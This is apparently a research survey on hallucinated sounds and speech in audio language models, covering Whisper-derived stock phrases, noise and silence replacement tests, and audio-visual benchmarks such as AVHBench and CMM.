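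Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition*, found that their model often repeated short acknowledgements such as "yes" or the Chinese "嗯" when voices overlapped. The model continued to invent these words even after they were removed from the training transcripts. Overlapped words were unusually hard for the model to predict during training, and some were unintelligible even to people. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model can detect overlapping speech but cannot recover the words, so it fills in ones that often occur in overlaps.

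Zheng and colleagues then changed the training to ignore the words that the model found hardest in each recording. On one collection of meetings, the character error rate fell from 26.22% to 23.61%, or from 29.71% to 27.16% with speaker errors included. They report that repetition decreased, but these error rates cover errors of every kind and don't show how many invented words disappeared.

### Where the stock phrases come from

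Whisper probably learned its stock phrases from video transcripts. An audio language model could learn them the same way, or from Whisper's own transcripts. Aparin and colleagues note that developers use speech recognisers to prepare training data for speech language models. When Niu and colleagues built the audio dataset MECAT, they included a step to remove known recogniser hallucinations.

Zolkepli describes how Whisper's tendency to invent speech could spread to other models even if developers remove the invented phrases from the training data. Distil-Whisper, a smaller recogniser, was trained on transcripts that Whisper produced and an automatic filter selected. NVIDIA used a similar process, with a filter for hallucinations, to build Granary, a training collection in 25 languages. Zolkepli argues that the filters remove Whisper's mistakes without training the new model to output nothing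 when there is no speech, because almost none of the remaining examples have an empty transcript. This could explain why a new model produces text over noise. It is a weaker explanation for why the new model produces the same phrases as Whisper, since the filters are meant to remove those phrases.

In Zolkepli's paired training runs, adding spoken stock phrases to the training data usually made Whisper write fewer words over recordings without speech, which shows that training data affects this behaviour. But Whisper is a speech recogniser, so a direct test for audio language models would train two copies of the same audio language model, with and without the suspect transcripts, and compare what they write over noise.

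Whisper's encoder is another possible source of the stock phrases. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni both have encoders derived from it, and both produced short stock phrases for MECAT's silent clips. Aparin and colleagues also reduced the text Whisper invents by changing the vectors inside its encoder. But a Whisper-derived encoder isn't necessary for stock phrases, because Phi-4-Multimodal and MiMo-Audio use other encoders and also produced them.

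In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stronger language model makes a speech recogniser invent more. They compared nine recognisers, five of which pass encoded sound to a language model already trained on text, much as an audio language model does. When the researchers blanked out parts of the speech, Whisper added many extra words, 86% of them in repetitive loops. The recognisers with text-trained language models added 38 times fewer extra words. Inserting silence into the recordings barely affected Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, but the error rates of Whisper and IBM's Granite rose steadily as the silence got longer.

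Granite also has a text-trained language model, so that component alone can't explain the difference. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the cause is how heavily Granite compresses the sound before the language model receives it. They also found that Granite fell into repetitive loops. This evidence is suggestive, but the recognisers also differ in their training data, so an experiment that changed only the compression would be more convincing. All the recordings contained speech, so the results don't directly show what these systems write when nobody speaks.

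The wording of the question may also affect whether a model invents speech. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, most models accepted far more absent sounds when the question was worded as if the sounds were present, but that study didn't test for invented speech in silent clips. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a sentence when asked what the speaker said in HalluAudio, but reported no speech when asked for a description in MECAT. The clips were different, so the wording may not explain the result. Zhao and colleagues' rewording test doesn't resolve this because the reworded questions kept their original meaning, including any assumption that someone was speaking. Researchers could isolate the effect of that assumption by asking both "Is anyone speaking?" and "What does the speaker say?" about the same silent clips.

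## Replacing the signal to see how often answers come from the language prior

If a model quotes a speaker when the recording is silent, the words can't have come from the recording. Signal replacement applies this idea to ordinary benchmark questions. The tester keeps the question, replaces the recording with noise or silence (or leaves it out), and checks how much of the model's score remains, since that part must come from the text or from luck.

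Some questions reveal much of the answer in their wording. One multiple-choice question asks what is happening in a clip and offers these options: a saw is cutting wood, wood is cutting a saw, animals are making noise, or people are talking. Another asks for the source of "the moo sound". A model that answers "a cow" when the audio is replaced with silence has relied on its language prior, but the benchmark marks the answer correct.

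### Noise in place of the recording

Both questions come from *MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 10,000 questions. The paper also reports an early version of the replacement test, with random noise in place of every clip. The scores of GAMA, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell clearly, while those of MuLLaMa and SALMONN barely changed. The paper concludes that MuLLaMa and SALMONN may not always rely on the audio.

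All these models are now out of date, and the conclusion was shaky even then. With the real recordings, MuLLaMa scored 30.7% and SALMONN 32.8%, while random guessing gives 25.9%. Both scores were so close to chance that they had little room to fall when the recordings were replaced, so the test can't distinguish a model that ignores the sound from one that processes it but can't interpret it well enough to answer.

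Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025), in *MMAU-Pro*, repeated the test on a harder set of 5,305 questions, most of them multiple-choice. Chance on this benchmark is 23.4%, so a fair comparison should look only at the part of each score above that level:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{score without the recording} - \text{chance}}{\text{score with the recording} - \text{chance}}$$

For Audio Flamingo 3, the share is (47.2 − 23.4) / (51.7 − 23.4), or about 84%. Kumar and colleagues report the scores in the table but not the shares, which are calculated here using the formula.

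| Model | Real recording | Noise | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.7% | 47.2% | 84% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 38.7% | 34.9% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 46.1% | 31.3% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.2% | 30.6% | 25% |

Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored similarly on the real recordings. Without the recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lost three-quarters of its above-chance score, while Audio Flamingo 3 lost only about a sixth. These fractions are approximate because the overall scores include some open-ended questions with no clear chance level.

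Kumar and colleagues say the falls in score confirm that all four models attend to the sound, and that the questions contain few cues a model could exploit without it. The first conclusion is probably true in a weak sense, because even the smallest fall, 3.8 points for Phi-4-Multimodal, is too large to be random variation over so many questions. But a model can attend to the sound and still get most of its score from something else, as Audio Flamingo 3 seems to. The second conclusion is hard to accept when a model given only noise scores twice the chance level.

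They also argue that offering more options makes models rely less on the language prior. On 177 questions, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from 51.4% with three options to 37.8% with ten. However, chance accuracy fell from 33.3% to 10%, so the model's lead over chance grew from 18 points to 28. Extra options make a random guess less likely to be right. To learn whether they also make text cues less useful, we would need to run the ten-option questions with noise in place of the audio.

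A small fall in accuracy can mean that a model does badly with or without the audio, rather than that it answers well from text. On *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical recordings, Audio Flamingo 3 did badly in both conditions, scoring 24.1% with the audio and 21.0% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.5% to 38.1% on the same questions.

### Leaving the audio out

Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, gave eight models the questions from three benchmarks without the audio. They left the audio out rather than replace it with silence, because earlier work had found that silence can affect a model's answers. The models kept 60–72% of their scores.

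That figure is the ratio of the two scores, so it counts lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% with audio and guesses at random among four options without it would "keep" half its score. The last column below instead applies the surviving-share formula to the averages that Foo and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Chance | Simple ratio | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
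| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 60.5% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro, multiple choice | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72.1% | 42% |

So text still accounts for a large share, roughly 30–45%, of these models' above-chance accuracy. The MMAR figure may be too high, because *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts chance on that benchmark at 29.3%, which would reduce the surviving share to 18%.

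Correcting for chance matters even more for individual models. Without audio, DeSTA-2.5 scores 28.1% on MMAU, barely above chance. That is 43.1% of its score with audio by the simple ratio, but only 8% after the correction. The corrected figure for Audio Flamingo 3 is 72%.

Audio Flamingo 3 also had the highest score without audio on MMAU, at 60.9%. This can't be due only to its underlying language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 45.5% on the same questions before any audio training. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B uses the same language model and scored 48.7% without audio. Something in Audio Flamingo 3's training seems to have made it much better at answering questions about recordings it hasn't heard.

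Testing an ordinary text model is therefore a poor way to find out whether a benchmark needs sound. Kumar and colleagues gave five text models the MMAU-Pro questions, got scores between 16.3% and 32.9%, and took this as further evidence that the questions require listening. But Audio Flamingo 3 scored far higher than any of them even when noise replaced the audio. The lowest text-model score, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is also suspicious because it is well below chance, and Foo and colleagues measured 31.2% for the same model on the multiple-choice part of the benchmark.

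Testing text models can still expose a bad benchmark. In *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025), text models without the audio scored higher on both MMAU and MMAR than Qwen-Audio-Chat, which had the recordings.

On MMAU-Pro, scores on questions about environmental sounds, the category closest to hallucinated sound events, depended very little on the audio. Foo and colleagues found that these scores averaged 44.5% with the recordings and 41.6% without them, compared with 57.6% and 33.0% for speech. The difference may be due more to the questions than to the kind of sound, because on MMAU, scores on environmental-sound questions depended on the audio almost as much as scores on speech questions did.

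### Why the text gives so much away

He et al. built a training set of 571,118 multiple-choice questions. A language model wrote the questions from descriptions of recordings, with instructions that nobody should be able to answer them without listening. They gave the questions to three audio language models with 30 seconds of silence in place of the recordings. At least two of the three models answered correctly on 54.8% of the questions. If all three had guessed independently among four options, this would have happened on about 16%.

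Another language model sorted these easy questions into two groups. In 31.1% of them, the answer followed from the wording of the question and options. He et al. attribute the other 68.9% to knowledge recalled from training, such as which sounds usually go together. But this second group contains every question not placed in the first, so it must also include lucky guesses.

Even without the question, the answer options can reveal much of what the tester wants to know. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) removed the question but kept the recording and the options, and average accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 54.2%. This doesn't measure the language prior, because the models still received the recording.

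Filtering a benchmark can remove many of these cues. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang and colleagues (2025) started with a music benchmark on which text models scored up to 56.4%. They used the probabilities that text models assigned to the answers to select questions that depend on hearing the music. On these questions, text models scored at chance, and audio language models did much worse when noise replaced the music.

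### What models learn from training on silence

Developers often train a finished model further on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, tested whether this improves the model's use of audio. A common form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers raised Qwen2-Audio's score on MMAU by 14.8 points. When silence replaced the test recordings, the trained model still scored 11.2 points higher than the original.

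The researchers then replaced all the recordings in the training set with silence. A model given this extra training still gained 7.6 points when tested on real recordings. This may help explain why Audio Flamingo 3 did so well without audio, although the experiment used other models.

When Chen and colleagues removed the answer options and had a language model judge the free answers, the 14.8-point gain shrank to 2.3 points, so the extra training had mostly taught the model to choose well from a list. Training the model on open questions didn't help much either.

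The training also made Qwen2-Audio more likely to choose one of the options. The share of its MMAU replies that matched none of them fell from 17.2% to 7.6%. Some of those unmatched replies may have been refusals or honest statements of doubt. Any reply that the scorer couldn't match to an option received zero reward, so the method would discourage a model from saying that it heard nothing.

In one example, the clip contains somebody whistling and the options are four nursery rhymes. The original model wrongly chose "London Bridge Is Falling Down". The trained model correctly chose "Mary Had a Little Lamb", but it made the same choice when given silence instead. When asked about a nursery rhyme or children's song without any options, it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" for both the whistling and the silence. It never gave that answer when the question mentioned neither.

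### When the prompt contains the transcript

The most extreme survival rate comes from a test whose prompt contains the answer. In *Listen, Do Not Copy*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) wanted to help models transcribe difficult recordings by adding written notes about the scene. They first tried adding the full transcript, which raised the average score of three models on a mix of tasks from about 53% to 94%.

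All three models scored 100% when silence replaced the recording. When the transcript in the prompt was wrong, Qwen3-Omni copied it 94.2% of the time and MiniCPM-o 4.5 did so 99.8% of the time. Ming-flash-omni-2.0 copied it only 47.0% of the time, mainly because it often failed to follow the answer format.

This is closer to the experiments in which a user assumes a wrong answer. It differs from relying on a language prior because the model doesn't have to guess anything. A model could also reasonably assume that a transcript in its instructions is reliable. Even so, a "correct" transcript of a silent track includes speech that isn't in the recording.

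Zhang and colleagues used the silent test to write better notes, which should help with the real recording but not without it. Their final notes give the times when someone is speaking, the noise level, or a shuffled and incomplete list of words. With these notes, the combined score on transcription and speaker counting fell to 0% on silence.

That 0% shows that the notes don't reveal the answers, but it doesn't show that the models recognised the silence. The transcription test requires the word error rate on silent recordings, averaged over speakers, to be at least 100%. An empty transcript omits every word of the original and scores exactly 100%. A transcript full of invented sentences usually scores about 100% or more. The test counts both as successes, although only the empty transcript is free of hallucination.

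### Silence can change answers too

The replacement test relies on the assumption that silence itself does not affect a model's answers. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, tested this assumption with written problems that need no audio. They gave six models the problems without audio, then with five seconds of silence, faint noise, or an unrelated recording, which should not change the answers.

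Accuracy alone could hide changes that cancel out, so they also report an influence rate:

$$\text{influence rate} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong} \to \text{right}} + n_{\text{right} \to \text{wrong}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, and the numerator counts the problems where adding the audio changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. The rate leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, so it understates how often the answers change. The table gives the results for two models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

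| Model and test | Accuracy: no audio / silence / noise | Influence rate: silence / noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, arithmetic | 79.2% / 79.2% / 78.6% | 10.2% / 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, science | 77.8% / 77.7% / 77.1% | 9.0% / 10.1% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, arithmetic | 81.2% / 80.2% / 80.3% | 13.0% / 14.4% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, science | 78.8% / 76.3% / 74.4% | 15.7% / 16.6% |

In the first row, silence changed the result on one problem in ten but left accuracy unchanged, because about 5% of problems went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right. The effect grew with longer silence and louder noise, and was smaller in larger models.

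Many of the changes were probably on problems where the model was already nearly undecided. When Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem and took the most common one, the influence rate for silence on arithmetic fell from 10.2% to 4.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 13.0% to 6.4% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Telling the models to focus on the useful input made little consistent difference.

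These results don't undermine the high scores that remained when noise replaced the recordings. Silence changed overall accuracy by at most a few points, far less than the gap between chance and Audio Flamingo 3's score on noise. The results also help to address the possibility that noise might have lowered MMAU-Pro scores by disturbing the models' reasoning instead of by removing information. In Li and colleagues' tests, noise disturbed Phi-4-Multimodal about as much as everyday recordings did, with accuracies within 1.3 points of each other. The model's score fell by more than that on MMAU-Pro, 3.8 points, so it probably did use the recordings a little.

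The influence rate is a bigger problem for anyone who labels individual questions. He et al. call a question easy if models answer it correctly when given 30 seconds of silence, the longest duration Li et al. tried and among the most disruptive. Foo et al. avoid silence but face a similar difficulty. Their averages imply that models got 5–8% of questions right only when the audio was missing. They call these cases "audio-harmful", but ordinary instability and lucky guesses could produce many of them. Corrective methods such as *TAD* (2026), which subtract the model's prediction on silence, also depend on silence being a good substitute for no audio.

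### Answering, guessing and claiming to hear

The score that remains after the recording is replaced with noise or silence can mix three kinds of answer. The model may have worked out the answer from the text, as with the cow that moos. It may have guessed because it had to pick an option. Or it may have claimed to hear something in the noise or silence. Only the third is a hallucinated sound, and a multiple-choice score can't separate it from the other two, so Audio Flamingo 3's 84% is not a hallucination rate.

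The reverse is also true. A model could invent a sound in every reply over silence and still have a surviving share near zero, as long as it invented the wrong sounds. Someone who wants to measure hallucination has to let the model say that there is nothing to hear, and most of these tests don't:

- MMAU tells the model to choose one option.
- MMAU-Pro compares the reply with each option and assigns it to the most similar one. A reply such as "I hear only static" would therefore count as a vote for some option, and could even be marked correct.
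- In Chen and colleagues' open questions, a model is free to say that the clip is silent, but the judge compares the reply with the answer for the original recording and would mark it wrong.
- Zhang and colleagues accept an empty transcript over silence, but they don't separate it from an invented one.

A noise test could offer "None of the above" as an option, as Kuan and Lee do with real recordings.

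Models often invent speech even when they can reply freely, as they did with Zhao and colleagues' noise-only clips and Niu and colleagues' silent clips. But those prompts asked about speech, which may have made invented speech more likely.

Open-ended questions also need careful scoring. On the open-ended part of MMAU-Pro, Foo and colleagues found an average score of 66.0% with the audio and 67.9% without it. They suggest that audio can distract a model when the text contains strong hints. Alternatively, the scoring may be too generous. The judge, a small language model, scores relevance, completeness and clarity as well as correctness, so a fluent but made-up answer might score well.

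*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) uses a more suitable measure. It removes the sound from videos and asks the model to describe the audio. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that describe any concrete sound instead of reporting silence. A model that always reported silence would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the paper also measures "false silence", the share of replies that report silence when the video has real sound. The two rates work like the false-positive rate and miss rate in a yes/no test.

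*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* applies the same principle to spoken passages. It counts an answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination and an abstention on an answerable one as an over-refusal. Some unanswerable questions ask for an unstated detail about something the speaker mentions, which makes it easy to make up a plausible answer.

Another approach is to have the testing software, rather than the model, decide when to decline a question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does this for music questions, partly by shuffling the options and checking whether the model's answer is stable. This may work less well when the recording is missing. The study that removed questions from the prompt also removed the audio, and found that the models became less certain but their uncertainty was a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

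*MIRAGE* (2026), a study using images, defines a "mirage" as a model describing an image that nobody supplied, without expressing doubt or saying that it is making an assumption. All the leading models tested did this often. The same distinction could be used to sort free replies about audio. "If this is a moo, it is probably a cow" would count as a guess, and "I can hear a cow in a field" as a hallucinated sound.

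Researchers could apply this rule to Audio Flamingo 3 fairly simply by removing the options from the MMAU-Pro questions, asking them over real and silent recordings, and sorting the replies into reports of silence, hedged guesses and claims to have heard something. The replies to the real recordings would show whether the model also reports silence when there is sound.

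## Sounds inferred from pictures

Some audio language models also accept video, and the picture can suggest a sound that isn't there. If the video for the ocean clip shows a gull standing silently on the sand, a model may report a gull's cry because the gull is in the picture. A tester can rule out the question's wording as the whole explanation for a wrong answer by changing only the picture.

Researchers build these tests in two ways. They ask about something visible that makes no noise, or they mute or replace the soundtrack.

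In an early study, *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models*, Nishimura, Nakada and Kondo (2024) asked Video-LLaMA "What do you hear?" about 1,000 videos and checked the answers by hand. About a third contained a hallucination (323 in the body of the paper, 332 in the abstract). They suggest that the model ignored the sound and relied on the picture. But in one of their examples, the model reported a crying baby in a video with no baby in it, and the most common error was giving a real sound the wrong source, such as a trumpet instead of a tuba. They never varied the picture, so the study can't show how much it contributed to the hallucinations.

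### AVHBench

*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether what a model sees leads it to make mistakes about what it hears, and vice versa. The benchmark has 2,136 videos, 1,030 of them with a soundtrack taken from another video. Its 5,302 yes/no questions cover three tasks: 2,290 ask whether an object is making a sound, 1,136 ask whether something is visible, and 1,876 ask whether picture and sound match. In a fourth task, the model describes what can be seen and heard.

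One clip shows a black dog and a duck on a lawn. The duck quacks, and birds chirp out of view. Kim and colleagues turn a clip like this into questions as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives an existing human-written caption and a list of visible objects from an image-tagging program. It sorts them into things that are visible and audible (the duck), visible but silent (the dog), and audible but out of view (the birds).
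2. A program inserts the names into fixed questions. "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" should get a no, and the same question about the bird should get a yes.
3. People check the sorting and the answers, and discard ambiguous questions.

A model's printed description of this clip includes "dog barking", which counts as a hallucinated sound. But the reference caption begins "A duck quacking followed by a dog", which could mean either that the dog chases the duck or that the dog can also be heard.

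Kim and colleagues asked six models, all now out of date, the same questions with and without the picture. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall of the three models that scored at or above chance in both conditions.

| Model | Picture and sound: true-positive / false-positive rate | Sound alone: true-positive / false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 87% / 64% | 82% / 53% |
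| Video-LLaMA | 100% / 100% | 93% / 77% |
| ImageBind-LLM | 99% / 99% | 99% / 97% |

Adding the picture raised PandaGPT's false-positive rate by 11 points, which the wording can't explain. It also raised the true-positive rate, and the model's sensitivity $d'$ was about 0.8 with or without the picture. Showing PandaGPT an object seems to have made it more likely to report hearing that object, whether or not the sound was there. As Kim and colleagues point out, though, PandaGPT and Video-LLaMA were trained without any audio data. A model that can barely interpret sound has to base its answers mostly on the picture.

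Newer models do better. *PACD* (2026) reports accuracies of 70.8% to 73.4% on these questions for VideoLLaMA2, OmniVinci and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Accuracy can still hide what matters here, as results from Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, show. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni to rely less on the picture, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They report overall accuracy and accuracy on audible objects. Because half the questions concern silent objects, we can calculate the rest:

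| Stage | All questions | Audible objects | Silent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 61.9% | 49.1% | 74.7% |
| After the first training | 67.7% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.2% | 75.4% | 71.0% |

Accuracy rose by 11 points because the model had learned to detect sounds it used to miss. It also invented sounds slightly more often, with the false-positive rate rising from about 25% to 29%.

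### The CMM benchmark

Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, divide hallucinations by their supposed cause. The first half of their benchmark, CMM, tests for errors that arise when a model relies too heavily on one source of information (language, vision or sound). The second half tests for errors that arise when a model has learned from its training data that two things often occur together, so it reports one when it detects the other. Each half has three categories of 200 clips, and each clip has one question about something present and one about something absent, for a total of 2,400 questions.

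CMM scores the two kinds of question separately. Its "perception accuracy" is the true-positive rate, and its "hallucination resistance" is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

Questions in the "visual dominance" category are about sounds that the picture suggests. In one video, somebody plans a woodworking project with a hammer in view, but the only sounds are speech and birdsong. The model has to answer whether the hammer can be heard hitting something. Questions in the "audio-language" category have no pictures and are about sounds that are common in training data or that often go with the source in the clip, such as barking when a dog only whimpers.

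| Model | Visual dominance: true-positive / false-positive rate | Audio-language: true-positive / false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.5% / 66.0% | 94.0% / 85.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.0% / 63.5% | 88.5% / 60.5% |
| Reka Core | 35.6% / 30.6% | 25.0% / 24.0% |
| GroundingGPT | 99.5% / 99.0% | 100% / 100% |
| FAVOR | 89.0% / 78.5% | 94.5% / 55.0% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 62.0% / 24.5% | 77.5% / 6.0% |
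| Qwen2-Audio | – | 98.5% / 65.5% |
| Audio Flamingo | – | 89.5% / 61.0% |
| GAMA-IT | – | 94.5% / 48.0% |
| SALMONN-13B | – | 93.0% / 41.0% |

Both Gemini models reported about two-thirds of the sounds that the picture suggested. Reka Core reported far fewer, but it affirmed present and absent sounds almost equally often, so it was mostly answering no regardless of the audio. VideoLLaMA2 was the best at distinguishing present sounds from absent ones.

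The audio-language results show that models also make these errors without a picture, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did even worse without one. But the questions differ between the two categories, and mistaking a whimper for a bark is closer to mishearing than to inventing a sound. SALMONN-13B's false-positive rate of 41% is also well below its 68% to 79% in Kuan and colleagues' test.

Leng and colleagues offer evidence for both causes. As they gradually blurred the hammer video, the probability of a false yes fell and the probability of a correct no rose, although the sound and question stayed the same. This is good evidence that the picture caused the error, but it comes from a single example. To test for learned co-occurrence, they calculated how often pairs of things appear together in training captions. Three models' false answers tended to involve the more common pairs.

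The two causes are hard to separate. A model can't infer hammering from the sight of a hammer unless it has learned that the two go together, so the hammer error fits either category. CMM's categories describe how the researchers chose the questions better than they describe what went wrong inside the model.

A more robust finding is that models wrongly infer sounds from pictures more often than objects from sounds. In a category that tests both errors, Gemini 1.5 Flash rejected 92% of absent objects but only 49% of absent sounds.

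### Muted and swapped soundtracks

Muting a video gives the most reliable labels because there is nothing to hear. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* tests models from 2025 and 2026 this way, using videos of falls, crashes and other accidents that would normally make a noise. The table shows how often each model correctly reported sound in the original videos and silence in the muted ones.

| Model | Original video | Muted video |
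|---|---|---|
| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 100% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 13.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 66.2% | 4.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1% | 0.0% |

The judge's instructions count an unclear answer as a claim to hear something, so subtracting the last column from 100% gives only an approximate hallucination rate. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* reports a stricter rate that counts only descriptions of concrete sounds, and it is above 63% for every model. That conflicts with the table, in which Ming-flash-omni-2.0 correctly reported silence more than half the time. Both measures indicate that the other five models invent sounds very often.

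The picture may not be the only cause of the nonexistent sounds that models report. The prompt, "Describe the audio you hear in this video", assumes there is sound, and models also report nonexistent sounds when given silence and no picture. Running the same prompt on a muted video with a blank screen would show how much the picture adds.

The interface that the researchers used gave GPT-5.5 only the frames of each video, without the audio. When asked whether sound and picture were synchronised, the model still replied that the sound of a man hitting the ground lined up with his fall.

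The researchers also replaced soundtracks with those of other videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro pointed out the mismatch only 18.3% of the time, and no model did so more than 37.3% of the time. A model that failed this test didn't necessarily hallucinate a sound. The prompt asks what the model sees and hears, so it could describe both correctly and be marked wrong for not mentioning that they don't match.

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) scores how well a model's description matches the actual soundtrack. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% on original videos and 23% on videos with swapped sound. In the paper's example, a car and a dog are visible but silent, and the only sound is an ambulance siren out of view. A model that reports an engine and barking has invented two sounds and missed the siren, and the score combines both kinds of error.

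Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, muted one instrument in videos of several people playing. They warned the models that some instrument had no sound, then asked whether the muted one could be heard. Qwen2.5-Omni said yes to 90.4% of the 73 questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper's table gives 31.5%, but its text gives an error rate of 38.4%. The correct answer was always no, so a bias toward answering yes could explain many of these errors. Traces of the muted instrument may also remain in the mix.

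### How much of the answer comes from the picture

Ma and Lin's main experiment separates the influence of the picture from that of the sound. They take two videos, such as one of a cello and one of a trumpet, and make all four combinations of picture and soundtrack. The question stays the same: "Is there a cello sound?" For each combination, they subtract the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes". These invented values show how the calculation works:

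| | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello picture | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Trumpet picture | −0.5 | −2.0 |

Changing the sound from trumpet to cello raises the value by 1.5 in both rows, so the sound effect is 1.5. Changing the picture raises it by 2.5 in both columns, so the picture effect is 2.5. (When the rows or columns differ, Ma and Lin take the average.) The picture's share is

$$\text{shortcut index} = \frac{|\text{picture effect}|}{|\text{sound effect}| + |\text{picture effect}|} = \frac{2.5}{1.5 + 2.5} \approx 0.63$$

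A model that answered from the sound alone would score zero. On questions about music, HumanOmniV2, which is based on Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 0.50, and the model that Ma and Lin later retrained scored 0.55. MiniCPM-o 2.6, from a different model family, also scored close to 0.5. When picture and sound disagreed, the model that Ma and Lin later retrained gave the answer that matched the sound only 43.1% of the time, counting unreadable answers as failures.

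This is the strongest evidence that pictures change which sounds models report, because the question and the soundtrack stay fixed while the picture changes. However, both hallucinated and missed sounds raise the index, so it isn't a hallucination rate. In the invented example, the model reports a cello when a trumpet plays, but it also reports no cello when a cello plays and the picture shows a trumpet.

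### First-person video and doubtful labels

Videos from a head-mounted camera are harder because much of the sound comes from outside the frame. In *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about 300 such videos. They separate foreground sounds, which the wearer's actions cause, from background sounds such as wind or distant music. The questions cover both real sounds and plausible but absent ones, such as hissing in a kitchen where nobody is frying. The table gives error rates.

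| Model | Foreground: real / absent sounds | Background: real / absent sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 43.8% / 72.7% | 36.6% / 60.5% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 64.8% / 79.3% | 47.4% / 69.6% |
| MiniCPM | 60.6% / 80.7% | 58.3% / 70.4% |
| ImageBind-LLM | 71.5% / 78.8% | 55.5% / 79.5% |

Seth and colleagues suggest that models do worse on foreground sounds because they rely on the picture. Yet the models also made more errors on real foreground sounds, where the picture should help, so these questions may be harder. The wording also matters, because about half of the questions are open, such as "Where is the music coming from?", and imply that the sound is present. In a video without music, VideoLLaMA2 answered that the music came from the person's handbag. The results don't separate these questions from the yes/no ones.

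The labels are a bigger problem because Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the models tested, captioned the soundtracks, and a text model used those captions to decide which sounds were present. If a caption omitted a faint hiss, a model that correctly reported it would be marked as hallucinating. People reviewed the questions, but the purpose was to remove repetitive and badly worded ones. *EGOILLUSION*, an earlier benchmark by Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, has 8,000 human-annotated questions on 1,400 first-person videos, although these cover sights as well as sounds.

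AVHBench and CMM have a milder version of this problem. Both use existing captions to find silent objects, and people then check the results. A parked car could still be labeled silent if its engine is running too quietly for anyone to mention. A swapped soundtrack can also add an unseen dog's bark to a video of a silent dog, so the right answer depends on which dog the question means. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* discards videos whose main sound is faint or masked, which makes its labels more reliable but leaves out the cases where a listener would most need help from the picture.

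## What internals and corrective methods show about the cause

Models often invent sounds that the text alone would suggest, whether that text is a loaded question or the start of the model's own description. A common explanation is that the model has usable information about the sound, but the language prior and the wording of the request influence its output more.

Researchers can test this by looking at how a model uses the recording when it invents a sound, or by trying to strengthen the recording's influence and counting the remaining errors. With the second method, they also have to check that the model hasn't just become more likely to say no.

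### How much attention the recording receives

Attention is how a language model draws on earlier tokens to write the next one. At each step, each layer assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. The total weight on the audio tokens is the recording's share of attention.

*Audio Hallucination Attacks* (Seth et al.) measured this share in Qwen2.5-Omni as it answered questions about absent sounds. The share was consistently lower for presupposing questions than for direct ones. This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that low attention caused the false answers, because the two kinds of question also differ in wording and call for different kinds of answer. If a presupposing question asked about a cow that is in the recording, the model might pay just as little attention to the audio and still answer correctly.

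Sun and colleagues instead compared real and hallucinated sounds within the same kind of answer. They asked Audio Flamingo 3 to describe 495 clips, then used the clips' reference descriptions to label each sound it mentioned as real or hallucinated. They looked at layers 15 to 22 of the model's 28, where attention to the audio repeatedly peaked. In those layers, the model attended to the audio about as much when mentioning hallucinated sounds as when mentioning real ones.

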